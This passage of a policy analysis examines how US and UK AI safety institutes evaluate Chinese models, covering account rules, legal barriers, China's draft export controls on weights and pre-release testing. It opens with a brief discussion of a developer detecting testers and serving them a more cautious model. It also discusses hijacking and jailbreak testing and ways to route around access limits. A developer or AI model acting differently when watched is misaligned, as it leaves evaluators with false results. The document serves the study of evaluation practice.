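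A developer can recognise a tester even if the model doesn't. An account is easy to notice if it sends dozens of browser flaws in a row or is paid for by a government agency. The developer could then give that account a more cautious or less capable version of the model. Nobody has shown that Moonshot did this with K3, and it would have been risky, because anyone could have repeated the public part of the test on the weights a few days later. A developer that never releases its weights would be less likely to be caught.

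### Why an institute may hold back its best tests

If CAISI sent HijackEval or PortBench to Moonshot's servers, Moonshot could store the tasks and use them to train its next model. CAISI already takes some of this risk with American models, but it has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and could hold them responsible if they misused the tasks. It could not do the same with Moonshot, which is based in Beijing.

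Some test questions are sensitive. Biology questions written with help from security agencies could reveal to a foreign government which steps in making a weapon those agencies consider difficult. A cyber test might include a software flaw that the maker has not yet fixed. The answers could be sensitive too, because if the model developed a working attack during the test, its developer would have a copy.

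These reasons may explain the choice of tests for K3, though the institutes have not said so. ExploitBench is public, so using it revealed no secret questions. But "The Last Ones" is UK AISI's own network, and K3 once completed all 32 steps of the attack. If Moonshot hosted the model, it now has a record of them. UK AISI either trusted the host or accepted losing the test's secrecy, perhaps because it has several other networks.

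Testers can reduce the damage by using each test only once. A Security generated new web applications with planted flaws for its comparison, so no model could have trained on them. It can generate more if a developer keeps the old ones. This works well for cyber tasks, where a program can check whether an attack succeeded. Experts have to write and mark new biology questions, so using each one only once would be expensive.

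For open-weight models, waiting for the weights is usually better. In K3's case this would have meant a delay of less than two weeks.

### Chinese models that stay closed

Testers gain nothing by waiting for a model's weights if its developer never intends to release them. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept some of the strongest closed, and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has done the same with its Seed models.

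Government testers have published little about these closed models. The CAISI assessments of Chinese models described so far cover DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, all of which release weights. As of 25 November, UK AISI had listed no post devoted to a Qwen or Seed model. Universities and private companies may have tested the closed models, and the institutes may have done so without publishing the results.

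The research firm SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. The article gives no separate figures for Alibaba and ByteDance, and the total includes open-weight models, so the figures don't show how many closed Qwen or Seed models had a published result.

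Tests of Alibaba's open-weight models are a poor substitute for tests of its closed ones. Casademunt and colleagues learned a lot about censorship from Qwen3-32B, but a larger closed model may be trained differently and have filters that the downloaded model lacks. A tester who assumed the two behaved alike could overestimate or underestimate the closed model's censorship.

Remote testing suits closed models better than open-weight ones in one respect. Users of a closed model can't retrain it to remove its safeguards, so they can get only what the service provides. If ordinary accounts can get help with cyber attacks from a closed Qwen model, a tester with an ordinary account can find that out. The tester could also measure hijacking and political censorship with public or disposable questions, provided the company's account rules allow it.

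A company can use its closed model without the public filters, and it can give others the same access. CAISI and UK AISI had such access to American models. Unless Alibaba or ByteDance gives it to a foreign tester, the tester can establish only a lower bound on what their closed models can do.

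## Account rules, regional blocks and laws that limit testers

A foreign tester who wants to examine a closed Chinese model first needs an account with its developer, which is usually easy to get. Getting access to the service that people in China use is harder, and the developer's terms may forbid many of the requests that make up a safety test.

### Opening an account

Alibaba runs two cloud websites, one for mainland China and one for the rest of the world. According to Alibaba Cloud, a customer of the Chinese site needs a mainland mobile number and must prove their identity before using any cloud resource. Individuals do this with a personal Alipay account that has already passed its own identity check, as described in Alibaba Cloud's *Individual identity verification*.

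Alibaba Cloud's international site requires an email address and a mobile number from outside mainland China. Customers must prove their identity only if they want credit or want to use servers in mainland China. They can do so with a passport or driving licence, so a tester in London can probably use servers in Beijing, but not anonymously.

DeepSeek lets people register with an email address or an existing account with another company (DeepSeek, 2026), although in 2024 it still required them to use their real names. The user agreement for the developer platform of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, ties each account to a mobile number (*大模型开放平台用户协议*, 2024). SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts AI models, accepts only identity documents issued by Chinese authorities for its online check. Anyone without one has to fill in a form and ask the staff for another way to verify their identity.

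If a government institute registers an account in its own name, the developer knows who is testing. Using a front organization breaks the rules at Alibaba, which bans customers from misrepresenting their affiliation, and at DeepSeek, which requires accurate registration details. A university researcher with an ordinary account attracts less attention and doesn't have to lie.

### Differences between the Chinese and international versions

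Alibaba serves its models from six regions: Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia. Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes* says that each region has its own access key and list of models. Alibaba also warns that products on its international site may differ from those on the Chinese site because of compliance requirements. It doesn't name the missing models in either the document or the warning, so a tester has to compare the regional lists before planning a test.

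However, Alibaba has offered at least one of its best models outside China. Qwen3.7-Max was available in Singapore when it ranked first among Chinese models on Artificial Analysis' index, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released*.

The clearest gap is in fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the customer's own data. In January 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Select region and deployment mode* (2026) listed fine-tuning as available in Beijing, Singapore and the United States. By November, Alibaba offered it only in Beijing. Fine-tuning is the closest an outsider can get to retraining a closed model, and it could show how easily a customer might weaken the model's refusals. To try this, a tester must now send the training examples, which might include harmful material, to a server in Beijing.

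Filters may differ between accounts as well as between regions. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen Cloud Customer Agreement* (2026), which governs the international service, lets the company give users different levels of access. It also mentions the risks of asking the company to change the "detecting threshold" of its automatic content checks, which implies that customers can ask for this. If Alibaba agreed to loosen the threshold, a tester could compare the results with those from a standard account, which would help to separate the model's own refusals from the filter's.

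A test result from Singapore therefore doesn't show what a user in Shanghai would get. This matters most for political censorship, because Chinese regulations give developers a reason to filter the domestic service more heavily.

### What the terms allow

The table compares three providers' agreements. Zhipu's agreement dates from June 2024 and may have changed since. DeepSeek's entry in the disputes row comes from its API terms (DeepSeek, 2025).

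| | Alibaba (international) | DeepSeek | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Bans probing or testing its systems for vulnerabilities | Bans this without permission | Bans reverse engineering and attempts to extract data, parameters or code |
| Harmful requests | Bans content that involves viruses or offends against public order or "national harmony" | Bans generating instructions for a crime | Bans eliciting prohibited content, including political content, and generating malicious code |
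| Benchmarking | No specific clause | No specific clause, but a ban on "unfair competition" | No specific clause |
| Publishing results | No specific clause | Users must check outputs, label them as AI-generated and leave out any that break the rules | Users need written consent to mention Zhipu's name |
| Disputes | English courts for British customers, arbitration in Singapore by default | Chinese law and a court in Hangzhou | Chinese law and a court where Zhipu is based |

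None of the three protects good-faith research. DeepSeek comes closest, since it lets users apply the model's outputs to academic research and to training other models, but only if they follow its other terms. A researcher who asks the model for instructions for a crime breaks those terms, even if the purpose is to count refusals. DeepSeek can then close the account, ban the researcher from registering again and report suspected illegal activity to the authorities.

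The bans on vulnerability testing are less of a problem than they look, because cloud companies commonly use such clauses to protect their servers, and a jailbreak tricks the model without breaking into any computer. It is unclear whether Alibaba's or DeepSeek's ban covers jailbreaks. On its free trial tool, Alibaba explicitly prohibits prompt injections and any other input meant to get round the tool's controls, so a hijacking test like CAISI's would break the rules. For paid use of its models, Alibaba does not ban prompt injections by name, but it can suspend customers who, in its sole judgement, are circumventing controls.

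Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek* (2025), a law firm's guide for business users, went further than the text of DeepSeek's terms. It suggested that the clause on unfair competition could be read as a ban on benchmarking if someone considered the practice anti-competitive. DeepSeek kept the clause in its 2026 terms. The argument seems weak against a university or a government institute, which doesn't sell a rival model, but it would be stronger against a competitor such as Anthropic.

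Some rules also restrict what testers can publish. On its Chinese site, Alibaba Cloud allows users of its free model trials to use the outputs only to evaluate the model, and forbids them to share the outputs with anyone else. A tester could apparently run a full evaluation there but not quote any of the model's answers in the report, though a table of scores might be acceptable. Zhipu's rule on the use of its name covers advertising "or other purposes", so on a literal reading a critical study would need the company's consent. CAISI avoided these restrictions by downloading GLM-5.2's weights.

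An explicit right to benchmark can also come with conditions. Sinnet, which runs Amazon's cloud service in Beijing, lets customers publish comparative tests of its services if they give Sinnet all the information needed to repeat the tests. CAISI could not accept this condition for its private benchmarks.

Providers sometimes enforce their rules against testers, as OpenAI did when it revoked Agarwal's access over his biology questions. Losing an account halfway through a test can ruin it. A lawsuit is less likely. It would be more awkward for a researcher who travels to China than for a government institute that doesn't need to go there, and the suit would draw attention to the test results.

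### Chinese law

Chinese law restricts people in China who help a foreign tester much more than it restricts the tester.

The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, control what data organisations in China may send abroad. The strictest rules apply to large amounts of personal information and to "important data", a category tied to national security and the public interest. Since March 2024, most companies have been able to export non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people a year without a security assessment or a standard contract. A test using invented emails and exam questions should fall well within these limits. Testers who put real people's details in their prompts have more to check. Alibaba's January guide made customers responsible for the legality of any cross-border processing.

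Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. CAISI and UK AISI test models and don't enforce laws, so the text doesn't obviously cover them. But the law leaves "law enforcement" undefined, and lawyers often advise companies to assume that foreign regulators might be included. A Chinese developer that didn't want to share its internal safety results could cite Article 36 whether or not it applied.

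Secrecy law creates a vaguer risk. A tester who downloads published weights or pays for a public API isn't handling state secrets in any ordinary sense. That changes if an employee of a Chinese developer describes an unreleased model or passes on training records. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers formal secrets as well as documents and data "related to national security and interests", but doesn't define those interests. Lawyers have warned foreign companies that this wording could cover ordinary business research. The law doesn't mention AI models, so applying that warning to AI testing is an inference. The most likely effect is that employees of Chinese companies will tell foreign evaluators less.

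In July 2021, three Chinese agencies issued more specific rules on software vulnerabilities, and these took effect on 1 September. A product's maker must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not publish tools for exploiting it. They also may not share details of an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation or person other than the maker.

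If a team in Beijing used a Chinese model to find a new flaw in an American browser, it would be allowed to tell the browser's maker, which is exempt from the ban on informing foreigners. It would not be allowed to tell UK AISI until the flaw was public. If the flaw were in DeepSeek's own software, the team could tell DeepSeek but no foreign institute. A joint Chinese and British test of cyber abilities would therefore have trouble sharing its most important results promptly.

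The rules clearly cover product makers and network operators in China. The wording is less clear about researchers elsewhere, and China would find it hard to enforce the rules against a tester in London. The rules still affect that tester, because if the tester privately warns DeepSeek about a flaw in its software, DeepSeek has to pass the details to the Chinese government within two days, possibly before it has fixed the flaw.

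It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. The agencies wrote the rules for "network products", including software, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the rules do not mention refusals or prompts. A Chinese lawyer could argue that a chatbot is a software product and a jailbreak is a flaw in its security. Another could argue that a jailbreak is not a vulnerability, because it makes the model write something its developer dislikes but gives nobody access to a computer. A cautious Chinese partner might keep unpublished jailbreaks in China until the question is settled.

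### Restrictions on the tester's own side

American bans on Chinese AI mostly apply to the devices and systems that government staff use. In March 2025, bureaus of the Commerce Department told their employees not to use DeepSeek on government equipment. CAISI, also part of the department, still published its DeepSeek evaluation six months later. A ban meant to keep official information off a foreign company's servers does not have to stop an institute from running a model's weights on isolated machines.

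Congress has usually included exceptions for research in its bans on AI from rival countries. The defence authorisation act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and limits contractors' use of it, but lets the department waive the ban for purposes such as research, evaluation and testing. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, a bill introduced in February 2025, would require exceptions for security researchers and national-security work. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from China and other rival countries, with exceptions for research and testing.

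The bans can still hinder testers despite these exceptions, because an official may have to approve and document each use, and approval may take longer than the test itself. A month's wait for a waiver would have more than doubled the time CAISI needed to test GLM-5.2. Agencies that expect to test Chinese models regularly could avoid such delays by getting approval for a whole programme in advance.

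A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 is a much greater threat to independent testing than the other measures, which concern government agencies and their contractors. It would ban everyone in the United States from importing AI technology developed in China, with no exception for evaluation. If a court treated a download as an import, an American university or security firm could not legally download a Chinese model's weights.

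The US Commerce Department uses the Entity List to restrict exports to organisations it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. It added Zhipu in January 2025. Anyone who sends goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to Zhipu now needs a licence, which the department will normally refuse. The entry has no exception for research or evaluation.

But the listing controls what Zhipu receives and doesn't forbid Americans to use what it publishes, so they can download GLM-5.3 without a licence. Using Z.ai's API is riskier, because each prompt sends information to Zhipu. Public information generally falls outside the export rules, so questions from a published benchmark should be safe, but an unpublished software flaw or a technical protocol from a government laboratory might count as controlled technology. The same problem can arise with companies that are not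 on the list, since some technology needs a licence for any customer in China. DeepSeek's API terms also forbid inputs that would need an export licence, so a tester who sent one without a licence would breach both the law and the contract.

These rules can still apply to testers in other countries, because US export controls can cover American technology abroad. A British institute that had received sensitive biology questions from CAISI might need American permission before sending them to Zhipu.

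### Ways round the barriers

A tester can sometimes avoid the developer's account rules by using a model on another company's servers. The American company Databricks, for example, offers Moonshot's Kimi models, though it bans customers from using them to build competing AI. Using another host keeps the prompts from the developer if the host doesn't share them, and it can put the contract under more familiar law. It works only if the developer has released the model or licensed it to other hosts. A tester would still need an account with Alibaba to use a closed model that Alibaba served only from Beijing.

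The tester could instead ask a partner in China to run the questions on the domestic service. The tester would then not need a mainland phone number and could see what Chinese users receive. But the partner would carry most of the legal risk, especially with political questions, and could not pass on an undisclosed vulnerability. It would be safer to limit the partner's work to harmless tasks, such as measuring how often the domestic service refuses ordinary medical or historical questions.

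For most purposes, the existing rules make testing harder but don't prevent it. A tester abroad can buy access to many Chinese models, ask public or disposable questions and publish the scores, at the risk of losing the account. The rules do more to block the most informative work, such as sharing new exploits between countries or sending secret questions to Z.ai's servers. Testers have avoided most of these problems by downloading models' weights, but China's draft export controls of October 2026 could make them more dependent on developers' accounts.

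## China's draft export controls on model weights

In July 2026, news organisations reported that the Chinese government was considering limits on overseas access to the country's best AI models. The same month, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in AI. Officials kept promoting Chinese models abroad. On 18 September, the Ministry of Commerce announced that people around the world had downloaded them more than 10 billion times, according to 羊城派's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Four weeks later, the ministry proposed requiring companies to get a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models.

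The ministry, known as MOFCOM, issued the proposal with the Ministry of Science and Technology on 16 October as Announcement 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The proposal would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Companies could not export a prohibited technology and would need a licence to export a restricted one. Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

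China has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and MOFCOM described this revision as routine and not aimed at any country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors called it "more than routine maintenance" in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). He pointed out that China has a growing lead in the industries concerned. Beijing has used the catalogue in a technology dispute before, adding algorithms to it in 2020 after the US government threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

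### Registration before the rules are final

The licensing rules are only a proposal, but the ministries also created a registration requirement that took effect the same day. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with MOFCOM before it exports any of the 40 technologies. The requirement also covers exports already under way. The company must identify the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value.

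Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering is different from getting a licence. MOFCOM wants to learn what companies are exporting, and the proposed prohibitions don't yet bind anyone. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration system. In its view, Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

It is unclear whether a developer has to register when it puts weights on a public website. A company must register when it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other cases. Open-weight models come with a licence that lets people in other countries use them, though a public download has no single recipient and usually no price. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example of an export that companies must register.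 The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. Each company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

### Which models would need a licence

The most important entry for testers covers the "core technology" of large models. This includes the weights, important checkpoints, source code, the design of the model, and methods for training it or running it faster. The entry applies to models that meet thresholds for any of the following:

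- **Training compute:** at least 10^26 operations, meaning the individual calculations a computer performs during training.
- **Size:** at least two trillion parameters, which is the usual term when counting a model's weights.
- **Rank:** a place in the global top ten for overall performance, specialised abilities, number of requests from users, safety, training efficiency or something similar.

Meeting any one of the thresholds is enough to bring a model's weights under the draft controls. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from the Chinese text, calls the thresholds 替代性判断条件, or alternative criteria. ChinaTalk and the American law firm Akin, in its English summary *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), read them the same way.

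The law firms treat the rule on models trained on "important data" as a separate entry, so a model could need a licence under either that rule or the one on size and rank. The Straits Times instead described the controlled models as ones trained on important data that also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. China defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model trained on it would need a licence even if the data itself never left the country. This requirement would not apply if the data was lawfully public, or if it made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer met several other conditions. Developers could not export a model trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, at all.

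The compute threshold doesn't currently catch any Chinese model. As of 20 October, the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. This is partly because Chinese developers are short of chips, and partly because many of their models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. A common estimate of training compute is

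C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time. By this formula, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If the model used all its parameters for every token, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. A limit on total size therefore catches large Chinese models that a limit on compute would miss.

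The top-ten rule is much harder to apply. The ministries refer to rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms, in China and abroad, but don't name any. Rankings often disagree, and a model could qualify on one narrow measure. A cheap model of modest ability might qualify because it receives many requests. In principle, a favourable evaluation by a foreign institute could help bring a Chinese model under Chinese export controls.

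According to Akin, the top-ten rule uses a model's rank at the time of export. But a new model usually has no independent rank until outsiders have tried it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online 11 days before it released the weights, which gave ranking organisations time to test it. A developer that released a model's weights at launch might escape the rule, unless the ministries accepted the developer's own scores.

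### The models that US and UK institutes have tested

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is over the size threshold. Its rank on Artificial Analysis' index would probably have brought it under the top-ten rule too.

The other Chinese models that CAISI and UK AISI are known to have tested have fewer than two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counted only four larger Chinese models since mid-2024: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The list excludes DeepSeek's R1, V3.1 and V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 models.

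This will probably change soon. DeepSeek and Z.ai already have models of around one trillion parameters or more, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass two trillion. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion. MOFCOM has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but if it keeps this threshold, most of the strongest new Chinese models could need a licence within a generation or two. Some developers might keep a model just under the limit to avoid applying for a licence.

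The rules could also affect a smaller model such as GLM-5.3, because its strength at cyber tasks might rank it in the top ten for a specialised ability. The ministries have proposed two further entries on cyber technology. One would restrict AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities if the methods meet certain benchmarks. The other would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if the technology is powerful enough and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

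These entries may be meant for specialised tools, since a general-purpose model that can write an exploit can also do a lot of ordinary programming. If MOFCOM applied them to general models, foreign governments could have the most trouble obtaining the models they most want to test for cyber risk.

The ministries' proposal excludes AI technology that has entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. CAISI could therefore keep testing Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and anyone else could still download them, but the controls could restrict access to their successors.

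### Access through online services

MOFCOM explained the exemption for online services in answers to reporters, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted. The ministry said the controls would apply when a restricted technology moves from China to another country. Someone in London who sends prompts to a model in Beijing receives its answers but not its weights, so nothing restricted moves. The ministry therefore excludes APIs, apps, websites and other online software. It also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's own device, though it has not defined these precisely.

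The table shows how the final rules would treat different kinds of access to a restricted model if the ministries adopted them as proposed.

| Kind of access | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | No licence |
| Lightweight version on the user's device | No licence |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Another company's servers abroad | Licence |
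| Weights given privately to a foreign tester | Licence |
| First public release of the weights | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Weights that are already public | No licence |

If MOFCOM refused a licence for a model's public release, foreign testers could still use the developer's online service, but they could not run or retrain the model themselves. They also could not use the weights on an American company's servers, because moving the weights there would be an export too. CAISI and UK AISI were in the same position with Kimi K3 in July, but this time they would have no release date to wait for.

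The exemption has limits even for remote testers. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that it may not cover technical documents or model files that a company supplies along with its API. A developer that described its training methods to an evaluator might therefore be exporting restricted technology. MOFCOM also mentioned only restricted models in its answer, so it's unclear whether foreigners could keep using a prohibited one, such as a model trained on core data.

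A developer would also need permission to give its weights to a foreign institute before release. MOFCOM has proposed automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources, and a developer could argue that a joint safety test qualifies. The ministry has also promised easier technology exports for some joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed. Institutes in member countries might therefore get the weights more easily than institutes elsewhere.

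Restricting the release of weights would limit testers' access, but it would also have some security benefit. If Beijing held back the weights of a model that could attack computer systems, criminals could not download them either. But the Chinese government and the developer would still have the model, and foreign governments would know less about what it could do.

### Oversight or closure

The main evidence that Beijing doesn't want to stop open releases is the automatic licences. MOFCOM said it wanted to encourage open-source AI, and that companies could in effect export such technology as soon as they had filed ("即报即出"). A spokesperson repeated this to the South China Morning Post, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). If the system worked this way, companies would have to notify the government before each release but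 wouldn't have to delay it. The weights would then be public and free of further controls, so testers would lose almost nothing.

China also benefits from open releases. ChinaTalk argues that publishing weights has won Chinese companies trust and users around the world, though it has cost them revenue. MOFCOM boasted of 10 billion downloads in September, so it seems unlikely that it set out to end them in October. The ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft.

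Other parts of the proposal point toward tighter control. One of MOFCOM's stated reasons for the proposal is that hostile groups could use AI to attack infrastructure and government systems. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone, including those groups, so automatically approving every open release would do little to prevent such attacks. If the ministry takes the risk seriously, it will have to examine at least some models before release and sometimes refuse approval. It has already proposed to prohibit certain cyber technologies, and the automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies.

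Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what the promise of immediate clearance would mean in practice. He thought the new requirements could delay or prevent deals between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies not to treat the promised concessions as exemptions that already apply.

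The two views can be reconciled, since Beijing may intend to approve nearly all open releases and still want the power to stop an exceptional one. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the draft, in both AI and biomedicine, separates underlying technology, such as model weights, from the products and services built on it. That allows Chinese companies to keep selling abroad even if the government prevents them from transferring the technology itself. An approval rate of 95% would not help foreign testers much if the other 5% were the most dangerous models.

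DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have reportedly registered under the interim system since 16 October. None of DeepSeek's models had passed two trillion parameters by 20 October, so the company may have registered for a larger model, because of the top-ten rule, or as a precaution. Registration shows that a company is complying, but not how MOFCOM would treat its licence application.

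Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test. Like K3, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the size threshold. Moonshot launched it online eight days after the announcement and released the weights roughly on schedule, so the interim system did not seriously delay it.

A registration system is easier to satisfy than a licensing system. ChinaTalk points out that developers also have a reason to hurry, because the final rules would not cover weights that are already public when the rules take effect. A run of large open releases this autumn could mean that companies expect to keep releasing weights as usual, or that they expect restrictions and are releasing weights before those apply.

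### After the consultation

The public consultation closed on 15 November. In Announcement 48, the ministries set no date for the final catalogue but made registration compulsory until it takes effect. According to Akin's summary, neither the list of controlled technologies nor the range of activities that companies must register is settled. The summary appeared on 20 November but still gives the deadline for comments as a future date.

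The conditions for automatic licences matter most to foreign testers, more than a change in the size threshold would, because even a very large model would remain available for independent testing if its developer could publish the weights on the day it filed. MOFCOM has not explained whether it could delay or refuse a licence after a developer had filed, or whether a model with strong cyber abilities would qualify.

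## Testing before release

CAISI and UK AISI test many American models before the public can use them, under voluntary arrangements with the developers. Their published results on Chinese models have all come after the developer put the model online or released its weights.

### What American developers provide

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024 and renegotiated them to fit the government's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

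Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST doesn't specify which safeguards. In CAISI's capability tests for the GLM-5.2 report, the American models had no system-level safeguards but kept their refusal training, so refusals could still lower their scores.

Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but its filters stop most attempts, so an ordinary customer succeeds at only 5%. A tester who can use the model with and without its filters learns how dangerous it is and how much of that danger the filters remove. Outsiders testing a closed Chinese model have only ordinary accounts, so they would see only the 5% and couldn't tell whether the model was weak or well guarded.

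Estimates of China's lag also depend on testing the versions without filters. Filters would have lowered the American models' scores and made the lag look smaller than it was.

The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. Classified testing could let evaluators use sensitive biology questions or undisclosed software flaws that they would hesitate to send to a company's ordinary servers.

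NIST's announcement doesn't mention technical contacts for the testers or a set period for fixing the problems they find. It also doesn't require developers to wait for the results before releasing a model. UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

President Trump set a longer period in his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He told several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offers five is also within the framework.

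### How the government delayed GPT-5.6

Early access can change a launch, as it did with OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in summer 2026. OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' abilities in advance. At the government's request, the company started with a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. TechSpot, citing The Information, reported that the administration would approve these customers case by case.

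*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) attributed the postponement of GPT-5.6 to government concerns about cybersecurity. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* cited an Axios report that the Commerce Department had approved a wider release after further government testing. OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July, some weeks after the preview began.

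Neither OpenAI nor the government has described a specific flaw that the tests uncovered, so the case is better evidence that testing can delay a release than that it makes a model safer. The arrangement also depended on OpenAI's control of the weights, which meant it could have cut off any partner or withdrawn the model during the preview.

### How late the tests of Chinese models came

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 the day before the planned GPT-5.6 launch, when anyone could already download the Chinese model.

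The table gives the delay between the release of a model's weights and the first published CAISI results on it.

| Model | Weights released | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 (joint test with UK AISI) | Due by 27 July 2026, online from 16 July | 23 July 2026 | None: 7 days after the online launch, 4 days before the weights were due |
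| GLM-5.3 | Around the end of August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Between two and three weeks |

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July. The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have updated it before publishing it.

CAISI worked faster than the figure for R1 suggests. The government did not tell CAISI to study Chinese frontier models until July 2025, about ten weeks before the results appeared, and the same evaluation covered V3.1, which DeepSeek had released in August. The delay for DeepSeek V4 Pro was also short, at about a month or less. CAISI published its evaluation on 1 May 2026, and AISI puts the model's release five months after that of Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, so V4 Pro was released in April.

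The number of days doesn't show how many people started using a model before they could read the results. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as R1 had in its first month. Few people were therefore exposed to it during its 36 days without an official test. R1 had become one of the world's best-known models long before CAISI reported how easily attackers could hijack it.

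### Why the release date matters more for open weights

If a developer finds a dangerous weakness in a closed model after release, it can still add a filter, ban accounts or withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing a model's weights permanently removes these options.

A simple calculation shows how this changes the value of a test. Suppose attackers use a weakness in a model to do an average of h units of harm a day. If testers find the weakness t days after release and the developer of a closed model takes another r days to repair it, the total harm is

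h × (t + r).

Attackers who have downloaded the weights can keep the flawed version, so the harm continues for the L days that the model remains useful to them. The total is then

h × L.

With GLM-5.2's delay of 31 days and a repair time of 10 days, the harm from a closed model lasts 41 days. If attackers find an open-weight model useful for a year, the harm lasts 365 days, or about nine times as long. The testers' delay, t, doesn't appear in the second formula because, once the weights are out, a result after one week does no more to remove the weakness than a result after eight months. A result before release could prevent all of the harm if the developer acted on it.

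Defenders can still use later results to decide what to prepare for, and companies can use them to choose a model. The calculation also doesn't apply to hijacking, since users have good reason to download a version that resists it better.

The calculation also overstates the harm when people can already download a similar model. Publishing a second model with the same hacking ability as GLM-5.2 would give attackers little they didn't already have. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for models that would set a new record among open-weight models, as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did in cyber ability.

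Delay also postpones the benefits of open weights. AISI notes that they let people use a model privately and build on a version that its provider can't change or withdraw. Defenders benefit too, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 during the July attack. But a developer that waits a month unnecessarily can still publish the weights, and it can't take them back once it has. This is a good argument for a short delay before releasing an unusually capable model, though not for withholding it indefinitely.

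### Hosted access as a partial substitute

Offering a model online before publishing its weights gives outsiders some of the benefits of early testing. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, so CAISI and UK AISI could publish their results four days before the weights were due. Moonshot could then still have postponed releasing the weights or trained the model to refuse more requests.

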